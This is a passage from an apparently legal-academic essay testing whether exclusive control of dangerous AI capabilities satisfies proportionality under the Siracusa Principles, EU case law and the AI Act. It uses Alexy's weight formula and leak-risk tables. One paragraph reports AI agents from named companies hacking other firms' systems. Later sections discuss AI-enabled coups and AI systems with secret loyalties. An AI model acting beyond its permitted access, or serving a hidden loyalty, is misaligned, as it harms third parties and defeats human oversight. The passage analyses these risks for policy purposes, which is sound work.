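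The Covenant contains no right to run a business or own property, and the Committee accepts complaints only from individuals, so a start-up put out of business by exclusive control could not complain about its lost sales. A microbiologist who could no longer publish a model or use one to find information might have a claim under Article 19 if their country has accepted the complaints procedure, which the United States has not. Researchers could also point to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research, though the Siracusa Principles do not cover that treaty.

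### National security and public safety

The Principles allow a state to invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. Paragraph 30 excludes "merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order". A state could probably invoke national security to restrict a model capable of helping a foreign army shut down the electricity grid, but probably not to restrict one that helps a criminal gang extort money from a few small companies.

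Public safety is a broader ground that covers danger to people's lives and physical integrity and serious damage to their property, so most of the harms people fear from hazardous AI would qualify. But Article 19 does not list public safety, so a government that restricts expression has to rely on national security, public order or public health instead. Public health is the natural choice for pathogens, although paragraph 25 requires health measures to be "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury". Blocking a model's help with virology would fit that description much better than taking the whole model offline.

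For both national security and public safety, the Principles also require adequate safeguards and effective remedies against abuse. This requirement is especially hard to meet under exclusive control, because the government may be the holder or may depend on the holder for security work. Someone independent of both would have to be able to inspect how the holder uses the capability.

### Stricter rules for emergencies

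The Covenant also lets a state suspend some rights, which is called derogation, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government might consider this after a large AI-assisted attack. The Principles set stricter conditions for derogation than for ordinary limitations. The danger must be exceptional and actual or imminent, and must affect the whole population. The state must also proclaim the emergency and notify the other parties to the treaty.

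Paragraph 51 limits the severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure to what is strictly necessary. If the danger came from a model's skill with pathogens, the limit on severity would be a reason to block only that skill. The limit on duration would require the government to lift the block once the danger had passed, for example because laboratories had closed the gap in DNA screening that made an attack possible. The geographic limit is harder to apply to software, since a model on a server in one region can serve users everywhere. That limit might still prevent a government from cutting off users abroad if the threat came only from people at home.

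Paragraph 54 would be the biggest obstacle for a government that wanted to act early. It requires an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and rules out measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Exclusive control usually rests on such an apprehension, because its supporters want it in place before anyone misuses the capability. Under paragraph 53, a state may not derogate if ordinary limitations would be adequate. Paragraph 55 requires prompt and periodic review by the legislature, and paragraph 57 bars courts from treating the government's judgment as conclusive.

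A government would therefore do better to defend exclusive control as an ordinary limitation rather than as a derogation. It would have to show a pressing need, but not an imminent attack. It could also keep the rule in place for years, whereas a derogation has to end as soon as possible.

States have not always followed the emergency rules. The foreword to Shirane's guidelines, published in January 2021, reports that almost 80 countries had declared emergencies over COVID-19 but only 18 had notified the UN. Habibi adds that the pandemic exposed a tension the Principles had not fully anticipated, between precaution and proportionality when the science is uncertain. EU courts have dealt with that tension in more detail.

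### The steps in EU law

Two provisions make proportionality binding in the EU. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies to all EU action, which "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights applies when a measure limits a fundamental right. The limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law.

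The European Court of Justice gave the standard list of steps in *Fedesa* (1990). The European Federation of Animal Health and companies in the trade had challenged a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, imposed by the EU's predecessor, the European Community. The Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate for a legitimate objective and the least onerous of the appropriate measures, and that its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to that objective. The first requirement combines two of the usual four steps, legitimate aim and suitability.

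The challengers made an argument at each step. They claimed that inspectors could not enforce the ban, that it would create a black market, that labels and better information could reassure consumers, and that traders would suffer heavy losses. The Court rejected these arguments quite briefly. It reasoned that the legislature has wide political discretion over agriculture, so judges should annul a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The Court did not find it obvious that allowing some of the hormones would prevent a black market, and it considered the aim important enough to justify substantial losses.

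*Fedesa* is a helpful precedent for a government defending an AI restriction. The Court listed demanding conditions but asked only whether the legislature had made an obvious mistake about them. Under that approach, officials could probably defend exclusive control by showing that they had considered vetted access and had a plausible reason to think it would leak.

### Closer review when rights are at stake

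The Court was much stricter in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). To help investigate serious crime, an EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The Court said the legislature's discretion can be limited, depending on the subject, the right involved, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. Because the directive interfered so seriously with the rights to privacy and data protection, the Court reviewed it strictly and struck it down.

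The directive passed the suitability step because the records could help investigators, even though criminals could avoid it by communicating anonymously. This reasoning helps a government whose AI restriction has gaps, such as not covering foreign models. The directive failed because it went further than strictly necessary. It covered almost everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and set no objective limits on which officials could see the records or when. It also did not require a court or an independent body to approve access beforehand.

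Whether an EU court would follow *Fedesa* or *Digital Rights Ireland* in an AI case would depend largely on who sued. A company that relied only on Article 16 of the Charter, the freedom to conduct a business, would probably get the lighter review, because the Court held in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that public authorities may restrict that freedom in a broad range of ways. A university could instead rely on Article 13, which protects scientific research, and a user on the right to receive information under Article 11. Those claims would be more likely to get closer review, although the Court has no settled approach to model weights or AI output.

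Vetted access restricts most developers less than exclusive control does, but it may require identity documents and long storage of users' conversations. A court might examine those intrusions on privacy more closely than the losses of a company that exclusive control shuts out. A government that proposes vetted access would therefore have to limit the data it collects, or its measure could fail review where exclusive control would pass.

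### What evidence a precautionary ban needs

The precautionary principle in EU law allows regulators to act before scientists are certain. *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence they need. Farmers had been adding small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council of the EU withdrew permission for this use in 1998 over concerns that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related human medicines would stop working. Pfizer, the additive's only producer, sued.

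The evidence was incomplete. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern. The Council relied on other parts of the committee's analysis, on reports from national and international bodies, and on an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. Nobody had proved that resistance from farm animals had made a human patient's treatment fail.

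The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that regulators may act without conclusive proof if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. Under the ruling, politicians decide what level of risk is acceptable, although they may not demand zero risk. Scientists must then assess the risk as thoroughly as possible, and their advice should be excellent, independent and transparent.

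Regulators may depart from their experts' conclusions, as the Council did, but they must give reasons of a scientific quality at least equal to that of the advice they reject. Pfizer also argued that the Council should have waited for ongoing research. The Court replied that the Council could act in the meantime, and noted that the ban was provisional and subject to re-examination. The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) similarly calls for regulators to review precautionary measures as new data arrive.

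Laboratory tests of AI models might play the same role as the rat experiment, which showed that one step toward the feared harm could happen in a living animal, though it did not reproduce the harm itself. If a regulator had a well-run test in which novices completed a difficult step in making a pathogen with a model's help, a court following *Pfizer* might accept a precautionary restriction. A warning that future models could be dangerous, without any test of the model in question, would look much more like conjecture. The precedent is limited because restricting a general-purpose AI model would usually impose a heavier burden than banning virginiamycin did. Farmers who lost virginiamycin lost some growth in their herds, whereas a general-purpose model has many other uses.

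*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Some of the researchers work at the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models within the European Commission, but they wrote in a personal capacity. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it points the model to the vulnerable code, which is help that a real attacker could not count on. If a model fails even with this help, it is probably not dangerous in this way, but success is only a weak sign of risk. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives stronger statistical evidence, but appears to cost the most.

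Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the least demanding test and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. They apply proportionality to the testing itself, because EU law also limits the burden of tests a regulator can require. The same ranking also matters for a later ban. If the Commission restricted a model solely because it had passed HonestCyberEval, the developer could reply that the Commission had stopped before running the tests that would show a realistic danger.

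They also add something to the necessity step. On their account, a measure is necessary for the level of effectiveness it achieves if nothing less burdensome is equally effective, and regulators choose which level to aim for at the balancing step. Exclusive control could therefore be necessary for an extremely low risk of theft, yet fail because vetted access costs far less and is nearly as safe. (What "equally effective" should mean is disputed.)

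### Recalling a model under the AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

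Oddly, Article 93 sets the fewest explicit conditions for its heaviest measure, withdrawal or recall. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and depends only on the article's opening words, which allow measures "where necessary and appropriate". Proportionality would probably fill most of this gap, since it would be hard to call a recall necessary on evidence too weak to justify a milder request.

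Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and Cornelißen expects that it usually will. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that had offered to add safeguards or limit access to vetted users could therefore argue that binding commitments were a less onerous alternative, and the Commission would have to explain why they were inadequate.

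A provider could challenge a binding decision in the General Court. The judges would probably leave technical questions to the Commission but check its procedure and evidence carefully. Mougan and colleagues cite *Technische Universität München* (1991), in which the court recognised that the Commission needs discretion over complex technical matters. The Commission still lost that case, over customs duty on a university's microscope, because it had not heard the university and had not shown that its experts knew the relevant sciences. The AI Office may be vulnerable to a similar objection. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began.

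Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include access to models for evaluation, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. Cornelißen reports that the AI Office had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers by the end of August. He also reports that on 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted on other people's systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

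In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. An investigation falls well short of a recall, and the Commission had not publicly announced one at that point. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply even to models that companies never release. If so, the Commission could still ask for safeguards, but withdrawing such a model from the market would achieve little because it was never for sale. A recall would be almost as ineffective for weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

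Article 93 also does not let the Commission choose a single holder. The Commission could in theory restrict every provider except one, but it would have to justify each decision separately, and the EU's rule of equal treatment would require a good reason for sparing the last provider. A member state might try to reserve a capability for its own intelligence service. National security remains the responsibility of member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used solely for it. But in *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied to a national security law that imposed duties on private telecoms companies. Rival AI developers could argue that EU law should likewise apply to an order to give up their models.

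### Alexy's weight formula

The balancing step is the vaguest part of all these tests. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, proposed a formula that shows what a court has to compare:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The upper half describes what the restriction protects, and the lower half describes what it burdens. *I* is how serious the harm or burden would be in this case, *A* is how important the interest is in general (its abstract weight), and *R* is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy grades *I* and *A* as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). *R* is 1 if the evidence is certain or reliable, 1/2 if the claim is plausible, and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The restriction is justified if the result is above 1 and fails if it is below 1.

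In the earlier example of the laboratory with sole control of the pathogen model, the danger to the public is grave (4), human life has a high abstract weight (4), and the evidence that other holders would cause a disaster is thin (1/4). Excluded researchers and companies face a serious burden (4), their freedom has a lower abstract weight (2), and the burden is certain (1) because the rule plainly excludes them. The case for the restriction comes to 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, and the case against it comes to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so the restriction fails, even though a court has given the danger the highest grade and human life twice the weight of the competing freedom.

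Better evidence changes the result without any change in the danger itself:

| Reliability of the evidence of danger | Calculation | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 4 ÷ 8 | 0.5 | The restriction fails |
| Plausible (1/2) | 8 ÷ 8 | 1 | Tie |
| Certain or reliable (1) | 16 ÷ 8 | 2 | The restriction is justified |

Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature in a tie, so the restriction would survive. A government in this example would therefore only need to strengthen its evidence from "not evidently false" to "plausible". A milder restriction would need less evidence. If vetted access imposed only a moderate burden (2), the lower half would fall to 4, and even the weakest evidence would produce a tie.

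Reliability is different from probability, and for AI the difference can be large. Experts might have excellent evidence that a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. That evidence would deserve a 1, but the formula has no separate term for the low probability. A judge could account for it by grading the danger lower, though it is unclear by how much. The AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets "combination" as a form of balancing, in which regulators also weigh the benefits of a system and the costs of intervening.

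The usual objection to Alexy is that the numbers are arbitrary. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing rights against each other, so judges do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively". The choice of scale can also change the result. Alexy allows a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256, which divides "serious" into 64, 128 and 256. Suppose a court gives the pathogen danger the top grade of 256 and the burden on developers the lowest serious grade of 64, and keeps the other values the same. The upper half becomes 256 × 4 × 1/4 = 256, and the lower half 64 × 2 × 1 = 128. The result is now 2, so the restriction passes on the same thin evidence on which it failed before.

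Alexy replies that each number stands for a judgment, such as "this is a serious interference", which a court has to support with reasons that other people can criticise. Some of these judgments are easy to defend. Alexy's example is a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets, which is a light burden because companies can still sell cigarettes, whereas a complete ban on tobacco would be a serious one. The health risks of smoking are grave and well established, so the warnings are clearly justified. For Alexy, the formula, like a logical argument, shows what follows from the premises but cannot prove them.

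This is a good answer to the claim that balancing is always arbitrary, but it is less convincing in close cases. Few people would dispute the grades in the tobacco example. In the pathogen example, reasonable judges could disagree about whether the evidence is plausible or merely not evidently false, and that choice decides whether the restriction stands. They could also disagree about whether a possible epidemic belongs in the same grade as the loss of a research programme. The formula cannot settle either dispute, but a judge who uses it must state which one decided the case.

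## Theoretical argument: when exclusive control could be the least restrictive means

Exclusive control failed in the pathogen example because there was little evidence that other holders would cause a disaster. Its defenders have a better argument based on the number of holders. Milder measures leave many holders in place, so if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, exclusive control might be the mildest measure that works.

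### The case for a single holder

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventive policing and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

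In the main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, rather than from several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The threat of punishment would deter most people, but a few would use such a bomb even if they suffered greatly for it. If ten million people could build the bomb and only one in a million of them wanted to use it, there would be ten attackers.

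In Bostrom's story, the US government might respond by banning nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities, which is close to exclusive control. The ban would face enormous legal challenges, partly because officials could not explain it without spreading the secret. Bostrom also expects the ban to fail because physics students would work out what the government was hiding, careless employees would reveal it, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

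Another argument, about deliberate decisions, comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, because only one of them has to underestimate the harm. Suppose five laboratories hold a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one laboratory holds the model.

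The most developed proposal for a single holder is the international body described in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs elsewhere. The body would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, vet its scientists and stop them from doing similar work after they leave. Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a model after training is too late, because its abilities could grow rapidly during training. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add that a sole developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety because it would not have to race competitors.

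These arguments favour a single holder only if one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could contain, and security measures could not make several holders about as safe as one. Outsiders must also be unlikely to develop the capability soon on their own, and the chosen holder must not be a comparable danger.

### Necessity as a comparison of risk and burden

The necessity test can be written as a comparison between measures. Let *r* be a measure's residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains while the measure is in force, and let *b* be the burden it puts on people's rights. A measure M is unnecessary if there is a feasible alternative A for which:

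r(A) ≤ r(M) and b(A) < b(M)

M passes unless an alternative would impose less burden without leaving more risk. Rivers (2006), in *Proportionality and Variable Intensity of Review*, likens this to Pareto efficiency, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Several measures can pass the least restrictive means test at the same time. Suppose that refusals by a public chatbot leave a high risk at a low burden, vetted access leaves a medium risk at a medium burden, and exclusive control leaves a low risk at a high burden. All three pass, because for each one, no less burdensome measure reduces the risk as much. The test removes only measures that impose more burden than their risk reduction requires, and a court has to choose among the rest at the balancing step.

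Some versions of exclusive control would be wasteful in this sense. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. A rule at that level would ban many models that could not help anyone build a weapon. If regulators could reliably identify the dangerous capability, a rule covering only models that have it would leave about the same risk and burden far fewer people. Hausenloy and colleagues would probably reply that nobody can identify such capabilities in time, and that computing power is easier to measure.

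The choice of alternatives matters just as much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites both MAGIC and a proposal to certify countries' regulation of civilian AI. The certification proposal would leave many developers in place. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and DNA synthesis through "a small number of closely monitored providers". A challenger could point out that Bostrom takes the danger of a black ball very seriously and still proposes several providers for DNA synthesis.

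The unilateralist's curse also has milder remedies. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists group decision procedures, deliberation and a norm of deferring to others. In the example of the five laboratories, a binding majority vote would cut the chance of a mistaken release to about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single laboratory. The advantage would shrink if all five relied on the same flawed safety test. But where their errors are mostly independent, a single holder would do worse than a group that votes, so the curse is a reason to make holders decide together.

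Preventing unilateral action may not always be good either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Past mavericks also published useful things that cautious majorities would have suppressed. This objection is weaker for hazards that could kill millions, because the benefit of one publication would have to be enormous to make up for one mistake on that scale.

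### How the number of holders affects leaks

The case for a single holder is stronger for theft and accidental leaks, because a vote cannot prevent them. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 0.5 percent chance per year of losing control of the capability, though real rates could be much higher or lower. If leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each holder. For ten holders this is about 4.9 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent for one.

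The comparison changes with better security:

| Arrangement | Yearly leak chance for each holder | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary holders | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| One ordinary holder | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten well-secured holders | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Three well-secured and seven ordinary holders | 0.05% or 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Three well-secured holders | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| One well-secured holder | 0.05% | 0.05% |

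If regulators can reduce each of the ten holders' risk to 0.05 percent, the total risk is the same as for one ordinary holder. Exclusive control then fails the necessity test, provided that strict security rules burden the ten less than exclusion would burden nine of them. That seems likely, because a laboratory that must pay for guards and isolated computers can still do its research.

The government could reply that it would secure the single holder equally well. One well-secured holder has a risk of only 0.05 percent, so ten would again carry about ten times the risk. This reply is fair if the government imposes that security. If it gives one company a monopoly and leaves its security unchanged, a court should compare the other options with the 0.5 percent risk that would remain under the rule.

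Some holders may be impossible to secure. A university with open networks and hundreds of visiting students, for example, might never get its risk down to 0.05 percent. In the table, seven such holders keep the total risk at 3.6 percent even if the other three have excellent security. That is a reason to exclude the seven, but not the other three, whose combined risk of 0.15 percent is still below that of one ordinary holder. To justify a monopoly, the government would have to show that no second holder could reach an adequate level of security.

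The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. Holders often use the same chips, operating systems and security contractors, so one flaw might expose all of them. If every leak came from a shared flaw, ten ordinary holders would leak together or not at all, and their combined risk would be 0.5 percent, the same as for one holder. If half of each holder's risk came from a shared flaw, the total for ten would be about 2.7 percent. Shared flaws weaken the case for exclusive control, because removing nine holders removes less of the risk. Competition could strengthen the case. If rivals neglect security to release models sooner, each holder's chance of a leak rises with the number of holders, and having only one would reduce risk by more than the table suggests.

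Exclusive control helps, but it removes only a small part of the danger when outsiders are likely to develop the capability too. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a foreign laboratory beyond the government's reach will develop the capability and release it. The yearly chance that the capability gets out is then about 24 percent with ten ordinary holders and 20 percent with one. The main effect of exclusive control may be to delay release, which is valuable if people use the time to build defences. With no outside developers, ten ordinary holders reach a total risk of 4.9 percent in one year, while one holder takes ten years to reach it.

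### The problem of "equally effective"

In the table, one well-secured holder leaves a risk of 0.05 percent and two would leave about 0.1 percent. If an alternative must be exactly as effective, no second holder is ever acceptable, however good its security and however much it could contribute. The same reasoning would justify a monopoly over a minor hazard, and almost any other extreme measure.

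Minimizing the leak risk would mean destroying every copy of the capability, which would reduce the risk to zero. A government that keeps one copy has therefore accepted some risk in return for the capability's benefits, so it cannot easily argue that no benefit could justify the risk from a second holder.

Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, shows that courts have the same trouble with ordinary laws. Germany once banned the sale of puffed-rice sweets that customers might mistake for chocolate. The German Constitutional Court found the ban unnecessary because labels would protect consumers equally well. Bilchitz points out that this cannot be strictly true, since some people do not read labels, and a ban prevents all confusion. The court reached a sensible result by relaxing its test without saying so.

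The Israeli Supreme Court applied the strict version in the *Beit Sourik* case (2004), over the route of the barrier between Israelis and Palestinians. The challengers proposed routes that would do less damage to Palestinian villagers. The court accepted the army's view that these routes would give Israelis somewhat less security, so it found the army's route necessary. It then rejected that route at the balancing step because the harm to the villagers was disproportionate. Aharon Barak, the court's president at the time, defends this order of reasoning. He thinks an alternative that puts any extra burden on the state belongs at the balancing step.

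Bilchitz objects that this makes the necessity test almost redundant. A strict test can also be too hard on governments, because a judge can nearly always imagine a slightly milder measure. Courts then avoid striking down reasonable laws by deferring to the legislature, which ends up judging whether its own measure was necessary. Bilchitz would instead count an alternative if it achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase from the Canadian Supreme Court. The judge would then weigh the lost effectiveness against the gain for rights. This is a limited form of balancing, because it compares two ways of pursuing the aim and leaves open whether the aim justifies restricting rights at all.

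The Canadian case, *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren* (2009), shows that a government can still win under the looser wording. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence. Members of a Hutterite community objected on religious grounds and proposed licences without photographs. The court upheld the rule by four to three because it thought the exemption would significantly weaken protection against identity theft. The dissenters applied the same test but thought the extra risk was small enough to tolerate, since hundreds of thousands of Albertans had no licence and so were not in the photo database.

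That tolerance can be added to the formal test. Let *t* be the extra risk that someone is willing to accept. An alternative then counts if:

r(A) ≤ r(M) + t and b(A) < b(M)

If the tolerance *t* is 0.1 percentage points a year, three well-secured holders would be an acceptable alternative to one, so exclusive control would be unnecessary. If it is 0.01 points, even two holders would be too many. The test doesn't specify *t*, and the phrase "a real and substantial manner" doesn't settle it either, because going from one well-secured holder to three triples the risk but adds only a tenth of a percentage point a year.

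If a leak had a one in a hundred chance of leading to an epidemic that kills ten million people, each leak would cause 100,000 deaths on average, and two extra holders would add about 100 expected deaths a year. If their work on vaccines and treatments would save more than 100 lives a year, three holders would be safer overall. If they would only duplicate the first holder's work, the government would have a good reason to exclude them.

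The remaining question is who should set the tolerance. Rivers distinguishes judges' deference to officials who know more about the facts from their restraint towards elected politicians, who have more authority to decide how far to pursue an aim. Rivers argues that judges should show less of both as the restriction on a right becomes more serious. A legislature could therefore set the tolerated risk for hazardous AI, but a court reviewing a monopoly would want strong evidence for the leak rates and a good explanation of why the tolerance was so low.

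Bilchitz would give judges a larger role. They would give the government's evidence extra weight only where the government has real expertise and the evidence is finely balanced, and they would examine claims that an alternative is not feasible. In *S v Williams* (1995), South Africa defended the whipping of young offenders partly by saying that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The Constitutional Court looked at the alternatives itself, including community service, and struck down the whipping. A court might similarly question a government's claim that securing a second laboratory is too expensive.

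Legal scholars still disagree about what necessity requires. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (Dekhuijzen and De Hert, 2025) asks whether the test requires a less intrusive measure or the least intrusive one. For exclusive control, Bilchitz's version is more useful than the strict one, under which a monopoly over almost any hazard would pass. Bilchitz's version also requires the judge to state how much extra risk they are accepting.

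### The danger from the holder itself

A single holder can also cause a catastrophe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do their work could remove that check. Davidson and co-authors identify exclusive access to powerful capabilities as a risk factor in itself, along with AI systems with secret loyalties or loyalty to one leader. They recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful AI, which is nearly the opposite of exclusive control.

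Whether the holder's potential for abuse counts in the necessity test depends on how the government describes its aim. It is part of the residual risk from the start if the aim is to prevent mass harm, but is irrelevant until the balancing step if the aim is only to prevent theft. The broader description seems more accurate, because a government that wants to protect people from a capability should care about every way that capability could harm them.

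Suppose, for illustration, that a single well-secured holder has a 0.6 percent chance per year of using the capability to seize power. With the 0.05 percent leak risk, the total is about 0.65 percent. With ten well-secured holders, the leak risk is 0.5 percent, but rivals with comparable tools might cut the chance of a successful takeover to 0.1 percent, for a total of about 0.6 percent. Ten holders are then slightly safer than one, so exclusive control fails even the strict test. On these figures, it passes only if concentrating the capability adds less takeover risk than the 0.45 percentage points of leak risk it removes.

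The calculation treats a coup and an epidemic as equally bad, though one may be worse. The right number of holders also depends on the capability. A rival laboratory with the same pathogen model could do little to stop a holder from releasing a disease, so extra holders mostly add danger. Rivals are more useful against a holder with strong hacking or military planning tools, because they can use the same tools for defence. The case for exclusive control is therefore stronger for narrow biological capabilities than for general-purpose AI.

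A sole holder may also mistakenly believe that its model is safe, and no outside laboratory would have a similar model on which to find the error. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security and control harder. Their proposal thus contains a less restrictive alternative, and a government that chose a single facility would have to explain why it had rejected the network.

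### Time limits, shared keys and court review

A government can lower the burden of exclusive control without adding holders. Some of these changes also reduce the risk of abuse.

The simplest way to restrict exclusive control is to put a time limit on it. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when a dangerous technology appears and closing when people can affordably protect themselves against it. A two-year rule that lapses unless the legislature renews it would fit that pattern. The excluded laboratories could plan to resume their work, and officials would need new evidence to keep them out. The limit helps less if whoever has exclusive control gains a lead in those two years that nobody can close.

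Several key-holders can make abuse harder. Suppose five independent bodies each hold part of a digital key, and the model runs only if three of them agree. If each body has a 5 percent chance of going along with an illegal order, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for one person acting alone. The safeguard depends on the bodies being independent, and would offer little protection if one president appointed all of them. Splitting the key also prevents misuse better than theft, because a computer usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief inside the system could copy them at that point.

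In the coup example, an arrangement like this might cut the takeover risk from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. The total risk with a single holder would then fall to about 0.15 percent, well below the 0.6 percent with ten holders. A sole holder with proper checks could therefore pass a test that an unchecked one fails.

Court review lets excluded developers challenge the choice of holder and the evidence for that choice. In Bostrom's story, the government cannot explain its ban without revealing how to build the bomb. A court could partly solve this by hearing the dangerous details in private, with security-cleared lawyers arguing for the developers. The developers would still be at a disadvantage, because their lawyers could discuss the evidence only with experts who also had clearance.

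Many people who lose the capability could still benefit from its results if the holder ran approved experiments for outside scientists and published safe findings. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing scientific breakthroughs among all member countries, including those whose researchers cannot enter the facility. A scientist who needs a vaccine design would then lose much less than one who wants to study the model's weights.

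If a time limit, shared keys and court review lower the burden without adding risk, a permanent and unreviewed monopoly is unnecessary under the formal test, because a milder form of exclusive control works equally well. A government might object that court hearings could leak secrets or that three key-holders might be too slow in an emergency, but it would have to show that this extra risk was real.

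### Whether the tests suit extinction risks

Some people who fear human extinction would reject this way of reasoning. Courts developed these tests for harms such as disease, crime and misleading labels, where people survive to correct a mistaken judgment. Nobody could correct a mistake that led to human extinction, and there are no past cases to study. The stakes are also so large that tiny probabilities matter. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives a year, before counting future generations.

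However, higher stakes do not change the strict comparison between measures. If ten well-secured laboratories are no more likely to cause a disaster than one ordinary laboratory, excluding nine of them gives no extra protection, whether the disaster is a local outbreak or human extinction. Even Bostrom's argument for drastic measures relies on necessity. He presumes that people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were "truly necessary" to prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

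The objection is much stronger when a court has to choose how much risk to tolerate or weigh the risk against the burden. Alexy's formula, for example, puts extinction in the same top grade as a severe but survivable epidemic unless the court uses a finer scale. A court could respond by tolerating less risk and accepting less certain evidence, as EU judges did in *Pfizer*.

Going much further than that is dangerous, because someone can claim a one in a million reduction in extinction risk for almost any restriction, and a court usually cannot check such a small number. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around very unlikely extremes may work badly in general. He also doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time, and had seen no data showing such a trend. Evidence about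 AI could confirm or refute that trend.

Extreme stakes can also count against exclusive control. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include permanently ruining humanity's future as well as extinction, and a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever could fit that definition. If a government asks a court to give enormous weight to a small chance of disaster from a second laboratory, it would have to accept the same weight for a small chance that the first laboratory imposes permanent tyranny.

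## Court rulings: restrictions on technology defended on security grounds

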